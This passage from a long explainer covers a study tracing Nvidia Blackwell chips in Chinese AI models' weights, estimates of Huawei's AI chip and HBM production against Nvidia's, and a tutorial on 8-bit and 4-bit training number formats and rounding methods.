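| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
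| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | no separate estimate | |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and is probably a further-trained version of it, so the six models represent five large training runs. Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper chips, as do the newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun.

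The only other explanation DePue found is AMD's MI300X. It normally has 304 active units, but a user can switch off all but 148 or 152, which gives the same layout as a Blackwell. AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently, which rules out AMD for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 377 surviving values where the two would disagree, 363 match Nvidia and none match AMD. For the other five models, AMD remains possible but very unlikely, because someone would have had to set up the chips in this unusual way.

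DePue told reporters that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had checked the results. As of November 14, no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

The traces identify only the chips that created the starting weights. A developer could in principle create those weights on one Blackwell server and then train the model on other hardware, though there is no obvious reason to do so. The method also requires published weights that still contain such traces, and DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

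The weights contain no information about where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access, so the study cannot show whether anyone broke the law. Someone almost certainly violated the export controls if DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, but renting them in Malaysia would probably have been legal at the time. Likewise, the Kimi K3 result fits Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used GB300s, but it provides no evidence about Thailand.

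The chip counts in the table are much less certain than the matches. DePue estimated the total arithmetic for each run from the model's size and the amount of training text, then divided it by what one chip can do in two or three months at 35 percent of its rated speed (six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The estimates seem to have changed between versions of the study, since ixbt.com gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in the estimates.

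Even 12,000 Blackwells would be only about 30,000 H100e, less than 5 percent of Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips and about 3 percent of ChinaTalk's for rented ones. Either channel could have supplied all five runs, so the study is little help in estimating the size of either. It is more useful for interpreting the leaked figure of 20,000 "H-series" chips for DeepSeek's whole fleet. The 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would alone equal 5,000 to 6,000 H100e, about twice as much as 20,000 H20s. DeepSeek's founder therefore more likely meant H100s than H20s, unless the company rented the Blackwells and left them out of its total.

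## How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so their total computing power is 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e), 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Huawei is by far the largest Chinese AI chipmaker, so its constraints mostly apply to China as a whole.

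High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part in 2026. Chinese companies have nearly used up the foreign HBM they stockpiled before US controls took effect, and Chinese memory makers have only begun to produce their own. By 2028 the weakness of Huawei's processors should matter almost as much.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production mainly from the memory it can get, because each Ascend model needs a different kind.

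| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

In the last column, each Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.76, based on their speeds relative to the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The total is close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Chips with foreign memory make up more than 40 percent of the total.

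Half of the chips are 950PRs. Epoch AI thinks they use something like LPDDR, which is cheaper but much slower than HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces LPDDR in volume. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth, which is probably why Huawei sells it for reading prompts and saves HBM for the 950DT.

The 750,000 figure comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures that The Standard published, so it would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half to reach the full 1.5 million.

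### The processors: SMIC

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors. It is the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7-nanometer-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030 because both companies are improving.

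A teardown of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made with this process found higher density, but the chip was much less efficient than its foreign rivals (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its yield, the share of chips that work, below 50 percent for 7-nanometer chips, against 90 percent at TSMC. Yield falls exponentially with a chip's area, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70 percent. With the same density of defects, a piece of silicon (a die) with an area of *A* square millimeters has a yield of:

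0.7^(*A* ÷ 137)

The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. The formula gives yields of 18 percent for the larger die and 35 percent for the smaller. A wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it produces more than three times as many working ones.

This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, has a lower total processing performance than its 2025 chip, the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis, McGuire takes the decline as a sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. The 950 depends on SMIC, while many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in violation of export controls.

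Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can make enough wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that a small part of this would be enough for Huawei. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats SMIC's capacity as an immediate constraint.

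A rough calculation supports the first view, at least for Huawei. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of the 950's size. At a 35 percent yield, about 50 work, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would then take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 percent of SMIC's estimated capacity. Even if the yield were half as high, memory would probably run out first.

SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. That is weak evidence of a shortage of 7-nanometer wafers, because the figure covers everything the company makes, and SMIC attributed its growth in the previous quarter mostly to simpler components for AI data centers. Smaller chip designers could still be the last to get 7-nanometer wafers.

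### The memory: a shrinking stockpile and a slow start

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million in the single month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the remaining stacks can support:

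1. Huawei got about 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. By the end of 2025, it had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight. A fifth of the chips fail when the factory joins memory to processor, so this took about 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after similar losses.
4. Memory smuggled in 2025 replaced part of the stockpile that year and saved enough for another 150,000.

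This gives the 430,000 in the table. The smuggling estimate is speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it treats unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors as sales of restricted memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could not make a million AI chips that year without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, at 240,000. Patel and colleagues' overall forecast was lower than Epoch AI's largely because they dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models, and half of Huawei's expected output now seems to use similar memory.

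CXMT is still learning to make the more advanced types of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, by the end of 2026 even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix, achieves about 70 percent, so CXMT would need about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers to make the same amount of memory. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like the previous generation.

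The shortage already affects Huawei's customers. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a report by The Information, Huawei told some of them that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some to find the memory themselves. Both memory makers say they comply with the US ban on such sales. If the report is right, Huawei does not expect to have enough Chinese HBM in 2027.

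### What China could make with its own HBM

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could produce using only HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. It adopts SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In this estimate, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chip designers grow.

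The estimate for 2026 is low partly because a memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so most chips finished that year use memory that CXMT started making before its expansion was far along. Huawei's estimated output in 2026 is about 120,000 H100e, and Nvidia's is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Huawei's rises to just under 1 million H100e and Nvidia's to almost 100 million.

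Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors, how much usable HBM each company gets and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the total gap. The same calculation works for memory bandwidth.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
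| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

China's memory shortage thus eases quickly, but Nvidia's faster processors cancel much of the benefit. How much they cancel depends on the memory in Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI assumes will be 256 gigabytes. Early reports put it at one terabyte. If the chip has that much memory and runs at the same speed, Nvidia's memory would supply only a quarter as many chips, and the compute gap would shrink to about 25 times. Epoch AI's range includes a gap almost that small, but none below 20 times.

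The 200-fold gap also understates what China can make without foreign memory in 2026, because it leaves out the 950PR. Adding 750,000 of these chips brings the total to about 500,000 H100e and narrows the gap to about 46-fold. They are much less useful for generating text, but their compute can be used for reading prompts.

### More smuggling, and the outlook for 2030

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a huge scale would raise Huawei's output but leave it far below Nvidia's. In a hypothetical 2028 scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's.

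Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan said that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China in late 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, that is $110 to $170 per gigabyte, and the same purchase would cost $300 billion or more.

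In the scenario for 2030, China expands its production of DRAM, the memory chips that go into HBM, to 2 million wafers a month and devotes 30 percent of them to HBM. This is optimistic, since some forecasts put total Chinese capacity at 1.4 million. China would then make 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

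This calculation relied on a guess about the Ascend 980's speed because Huawei had not published the chip's specifications. Huawei has since published them, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*.

| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 |
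| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 288 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 384 | 38.4 |

Epoch AI assumed a 4-bit speed for the 980 that would normally mean 8 petaFLOP/s in 8 bits. The published 8-bit speed is slightly lower, at 7.2 petaFLOP/s, so the new specifications don't improve the 2030 forecast in H100e, though they do in 4-bit speed.

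Huawei also brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, which narrows the gap between Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's in 2027. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's Rubin is about 9 times as fast as the 960DT. Epoch AI had expected a ratio of 17.5 that year, but it compared Rubin with Huawei's 950.

Total compute production may not change much, though. The 960DT has twice the compute and memory of the 950DT, so a given supply of HBM yields the same amount of compute with either chip. Epoch AI assumes that the first 950DTs will have 96 gigabytes, and the 960DT provides a third less compute per gigabyte than that version. The 960PR could add more, because its low bandwidth suggests that Huawei will again avoid HBM.

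### Can Huawei make up for weaker chips?

Huawei has designed a much larger successor to its 384-chip CloudMatrix system. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia GB300 rack. A full SuperPoD has about the same 8-bit speed as 23 GB300 racks.

Huawei had to compromise to link so many chips, as Epoch AI explains. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that other traffic can clog, so the system works best when software keeps most communication between nearby chips. One promising use is running mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. Spreading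 the sub-networks over many chips reduces the work each weak chip has to do.

Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) reports a simulation in which large SuperPoDs made a 100,000-chip cluster 2.75 times as efficient in training. Huawei also says that communication takes up over 40 percent of training time in conventional clusters. Cutting training time by 40 percent would make training only 1.67 times as fast, so either communication took up a larger share of time in the simulation's baseline or the SuperPoDs must have improved something else as well.

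Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use. According to Tom's Hardware, the one it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, the size of a single pod. A SuperPoD does not add to the supply of chips, however well it works. The 320,000 950DT chips expected in 2026 would fill only 39 full-size systems.

Huawei looks stronger in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that the bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24 percent a year since 2017, compared with 13 percent for other chips. They thought the next generation might reach parity, but Huawei's 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, which has 8 terabytes per second, and Nvidia's Rubin raises that to 22.

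The case for Huawei's chips on price has also weakened. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, and Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit speed falls from 6.75 times per chip to 3.4 times per dollar. However, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT. At that price, the B300 offers nearly twice the bandwidth and six times the 4-bit speed per dollar, though few Chinese companies can buy one at list price.

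The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that the 950DT's price had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months because of the cost of memory.

Software could improve faster than hardware. Huawei says it has made CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, fully open source and connected it to widely used programs such as PyTorch. The Ascend 950 also supports the style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move programs from Nvidia chips. Epoch AI sees a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips run more work on Ascend chips, find faults and help Huawei fix them.

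Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. Meituan's training run on domestic chips suggests that the problems can be overcome. Huawei expects many more developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

Huawei's long-term plan is to use a design it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of processor circuits. Stacking adds transistors without requiring SMIC to make them smaller, and export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Huawei says the first phone chip built this way fits 54 percent more transistors into the same area. The company aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031.

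An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip because it is larger and hotter. By the yield formula above, both dies in a stacked pair work about half the time for phone chips, but only 1 or 2 percent of the time for dies of 800 square millimeters. Huawei therefore doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack layers too, and that TSMC will pack the transistors in each layer about twice as densely.

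### Other designers, other estimates and market shares

Huawei's Chinese competitors are growing quickly. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, more than doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance for the year, to 100,000 chips, according to a source cited by The Standard. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing CXMT's new HBM3E memory and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Moore Threads plans a cluster of 100,000 chips with JD Cloud (Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*).

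These companies make China less dependent on Huawei, but they add less to the total than their growth suggests. Those that need 7-nanometer processors made in China must use SMIC, and CXMT is the main domestic source of HBM for all of them. Any memory that goes to Cambricon is unavailable to Huawei, and Epoch AI's model already lowers Huawei's share to account for this.

McGuire's CFR estimate starts with assumed chip counts instead of memory supply, and reaches a similar conclusion. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, which gives it under 3 percent of Nvidia's compute in the first year and 1 percent in the second. Doubling the chip counts raises these shares to about 4 and 2 percent.

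Epoch AI's figures for 2026, 1.5 million chips and just under 4 percent, fall between the two cases. McGuire's median was probably too low, since it was based on Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates that it made twice as many. The difference hardly affects his argument for keeping export controls.

Huawei seems much stronger based on IDC's market shares. Chinese buyers received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures in The Standard.

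| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

These shares are based on the number of chips, so an H20 counts the same as a B300, which is fifteen times as fast. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 678,000 chips. They would equal about 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s and almost 1.6 million if they were all B300s. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal between 290,000 and 435,000 H100e, depending on the mix of 950s and 910Cs. Nvidia's 34 percent share could therefore represent anything from a quarter of Huawei's compute to more than five times as much.

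The lower part of that range is more likely. Nvidia's legal sales of data center chips to China had almost stopped, and 678,000 chips in six months is far more than any smuggling estimate implies. Many of them were probably weaker chips that the export rules allow. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September, without giving any data, that Ascend's share of the Chinese market was probably larger than Nvidia's. IDC's chip counts for the first half of the year contradict him, but he may well have been right if share is measured by compute.

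## How can a model be trained with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers?

To train a model with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, developers round the inputs of its matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic, to that precision. They keep most other numbers in 16 or 32 bits. Groups of rounded numbers share a scale factor, which lets a few bits cover a wide range of sizes. Training with 4-bit numbers also requires ways to stop rounding errors from building up over a long run.

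### What four bits can represent

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, but with powers of two. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give a point between that power and the next. Adding exponent bits extends the range of values a format can represent, and adding mantissa bits makes the steps between those values finer. A name such as E4M3 means four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, which make eight bits with the sign.

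Most 4-bit training uses E2M1, which has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. For an exponent *e* of 1, 2 or 3 and a mantissa bit *m*, the value is:

2^(*e* − 1) × (1 + *m* ÷ 2)

When *e* is 0, the value is simply *m* ÷ 2, which leaves room for zero.

| Exponent bits | Mantissa bit 0 | Mantissa bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 |

The only positive values are therefore 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Their negatives and zero bring the total to 15 values, and the sixteenth bit pattern is a second zero.

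### Why one scale is not enough

Quantization replaces a number with the nearest value in a smaller format. The largest value in E2M1 is 6, so software first divides a list of numbers by a scale and later multiplies the result by the same scale. A natural choice is the largest magnitude in the list divided by 6, so that the largest number just fits.

In the list below, seven numbers are small and one is 24. A single scale for the whole list would be 24 ÷ 6 = 4. With that scale, 0.9 becomes 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225, which rounds to 0 because it is closer to 0 than to 0.5. Block scaling splits the list in two and gives each half its own scale. The largest value in the first half is 1.2, so its scale is 1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2.

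| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 24 | 1.1 |
| One scale (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Two blocks (0.2 and 4) | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 2 |

With one scale, the outlier makes five of the seven small numbers round to zero and nearly doubles the other two. With two blocks, the numbers in the first half barely change. The outlier still distorts the other numbers in its own block, so smaller blocks limit the damage to fewer numbers. However, each block has to store a scale, and an 8-bit scale adds a quarter of a bit per number in a block of 32 and half a bit in a block of 16.

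### The main formats

FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 and E5M2. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and for activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. It recommends E5M2 for gradients, which indicate how to change the model to reduce its error. E5M2 has coarser steps than E4M3 but covers a wider range. Its largest value is 57,344, compared with 448 for E4M3, and its smallest positive value is less than a hundredth of E4M3's.

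These early FP8 methods typically used one scale for a whole tensor, which is an array of numbers such as a layer's weights. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The numbers within a small group usually differ less in size, so DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 for gradients too.

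| Format | Each number | Numbers per scale | Scale format | Bits per number, with block scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | E4M3 or E5M2 | A whole tensor, or smaller groups | Usually 16 or 32 bits | About 8 |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | 8-bit power of two (E8M0) | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | 8-bit E4M3, plus a 32-bit scale for the tensor | 4.5 |
| HiF4 | E1M2 | 64 | 8-bit E6M2, plus 24 one-bit factors | 4.5 |

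*Microscaling Data Formats* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open formats that includes MXFP4. The scale in MXFP4 has no mantissa, so it can only be a power of two. The first block in the example needs a scale of 0.2, but the nearest choices are 0.125 and 0.25. With 0.25, 0.9 and 1.2 both round to 1. With 0.125, the largest value the format can represent is 0.75, so both become 0.75.

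Developers therefore have to choose between using finer steps and keeping the largest numbers from being clipped to the format's maximum. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) rounds the scale up for activations and gradients because this worked better in test runs. For weights, Hu sometimes accepts a little clipping to get finer steps.

NVFP4 is Nvidia's own format. Its blocks are half the size of MXFP4's, and each block's scale has three mantissa bits, so it can come within 2 percent of 0.2. These scales cover a narrower range than MXFP4's, so NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale for the whole tensor. Hu points out that this can cause a delay, because the chip has to find the largest number in the tensor before it can finish quantizing any block.

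A technique called Four Over Six improves NVFP4 by sometimes mapping the largest number in a block to 4 instead of 6. E2M1 has no value between 4 and 6, so when the largest number maps to 6, numbers slightly below it can have large errors. In the first block, mapping 1.2 to 4 gives a scale of 0.3. The number 0.9 is then stored exactly, and the only error is that 0.1 becomes 0.15.

Huawei's HiF4 uses larger blocks but adjusts the scale within them. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes blocks of 64 numbers that share one main scale. One bit for each group of eight can double the scale, and another bit for each group of four can double it again. A group with an outlier can use both doublings, while a group of small numbers uses neither and gets steps a quarter as large. Before scaling, the numbers run from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25.

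Luo and colleagues found that, for random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, NVFP4's mean squared rounding error was 1.32 times HiF4's, and MXFP4's was 1.89 times HiF4's. The numbers in a real model can have more outliers, so these ratios may not hold in training. HiF4 also covers a much wider range than NVFP4 and doesn't need a separate scale for the whole tensor.

### One training step

Most of a language model's arithmetic takes place in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of activations by a matrix of weights. Each linear layer needs three matrix multiplications per training step, one in the forward pass that makes the prediction and two in the backward pass that works out the gradients. If *X* is the layer's input, *W* its weights, *Y* its output and *dY* the gradient for that output, the three are:

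- Forward pass: *Y* = *XW*ᵀ
- Gradient for the layer's input: *dX* = *dY* *W*
- Gradient for the weights: *dW* = *dY*ᵀ*X*

The small ᵀ means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. A 4-bit training step then goes as follows:

1. The chip rounds the layer's input and a copy of its weights to 4 bits and multiplies them. It adds up the products in 32 bits and writes the output in 16 or 32.
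2. After the last layer, the software compares the prediction with the training text and calculates the error, also in higher precision.
3. Working backward from the last layer, the chip rounds each layer's *dY* to 4 bits. It multiplies *dY* by the weights to get the gradient for the layer before, and by the saved input to get the gradient for the weights.
4. The optimizer, the part of the software that updates the model, uses the weight gradient to adjust a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The next step starts with a freshly rounded copy.

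The three multiplications take about the same amount of arithmetic, so a method that uses 4 bits only in the forward pass speeds up just a third of the total.

Adding up the products needs more bits because each output is a sum of thousands of them, and small errors accumulate. DeepSeek found that Nvidia's H800 kept only about 14 bits while adding FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to 32-bit circuits after every 128 products.

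The master weights need more bits because each update is tiny. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and each step should raise it by 0.001. The next E2M1 value is 1.5, so a weight stored only in 4 bits would round back to 1.0 every time. A 32-bit master copy keeps each small change. After about 250 steps it passes 1.25, and the 4-bit copy rounds up to 1.5.

A master weight that settles near the rounding boundary at 1.25 causes a different problem. If it moves back and forth between 1.24 and 1.26, the 4-bit copy jumps between 1 and 1.5, 25 times as far. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) check for such weights every 200 steps. If the 4-bit copy has moved more than four times as far as the master weight, they set the master weight to the current 4-bit value, which moves it away from the boundary.

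The optimizer also keeps running averages of past gradients. Abecassis, Agrusa and colleagues stored these in 32 bits in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), while DeepSeek-V3's training used 16. A weight that takes half a byte in a 4-bit multiplication also needs a four-byte master copy, so low-precision training saves less memory than its name suggests.

Both methods also keep higher precision for the attention calculations, the normalization steps, and the layers that convert text to numbers and back. These parts involve less arithmetic or are more sensitive to rounding. DeepSeek does the same for the small component that chooses which of the model's sub-networks process each token.

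The same weight can also round to different values in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass sums products along the rows of the weight matrix, while the backward pass sums them along its columns. Blocks have to follow the direction of the sum, so a weight is grouped with different weights in each pass. If it rounds differently as a result, the gradients are computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

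Abecassis and colleagues solve this by giving each square of 16 by 16 weights a single scale, which works in both directions, but one outlier then affects 256 weights instead of 16. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues got better results with the smaller blocks of 16 weights in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026). They round the already rounded weights a second time for the backward pass.

### Why gradients are the hard part

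Gradients often contain a few very large numbers and many tiny ones. As in the example above, the large ones set the scale and the tiny ones round to zero. One such error does little harm, but rounding to the nearest value repeats it at every step. A weight whose gradient is always small may therefore never receive the many small updates it needs. Errors in *dX* also pass back through all the earlier layers.

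Weights tolerate rounding better, because training can adjust them to the values the format offers. Still, Abecassis and colleagues found that rounding in the forward pass caused most of the small loss in quality that remained at the end of their main run. Badly rounded gradients are more dangerous because they can make training fail.

#### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two nearest values, with better odds for the closer one. The probability of rounding *x* up is:

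(*x* − lower value) ÷ (upper value − lower value)

For example, a gradient that is 0.1 after scaling lies between the E2M1 values 0 and 0.5. Rounding to the nearest value always gives 0. Stochastic rounding gives 0.5 with a probability of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 20 percent and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as the original gradient.

Over 1,000 steps with the same gradient, the correct total is 100. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0. Stochastic rounding gives about 100, and the total is between 94 and 106 roughly two thirds of the time.

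Stochastic rounding adds more noise to each step than rounding to the nearest value. For the value 0.1, its mean squared error is four times as large. The extra noise is worth accepting for gradients because random errors largely cancel out over many steps, while errors in one direction add up. It is not worth accepting in the forward pass. When Abecassis and colleagues applied stochastic rounding to weights or activations in a small model, training failed.

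Stochastic rounding can do more harm than good for gradients too if the format is precise enough. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that it helped training with MXFP4 but hurt training with HiF4. They think HiF4 already keeps most of the small numbers that stochastic rounding is meant to save.

A newer method, MS-EDEN, is also correct on average but adds less noise. It mixes the numbers with a random rotation, rounds them to the nearest value, and then adjusts each block's scale to correct the bias. Only the scales are rounded randomly. Agrusa and colleagues found no clear benefit from using MS-EDEN on weights and activations in the backward pass in addition to gradients, which supports the view that gradients are the main source of harmful bias.

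#### Random Hadamard transforms

A Hadamard transform spreads an outlier over its neighbors before rounding. It replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of all of them. For four numbers, the matrix is:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

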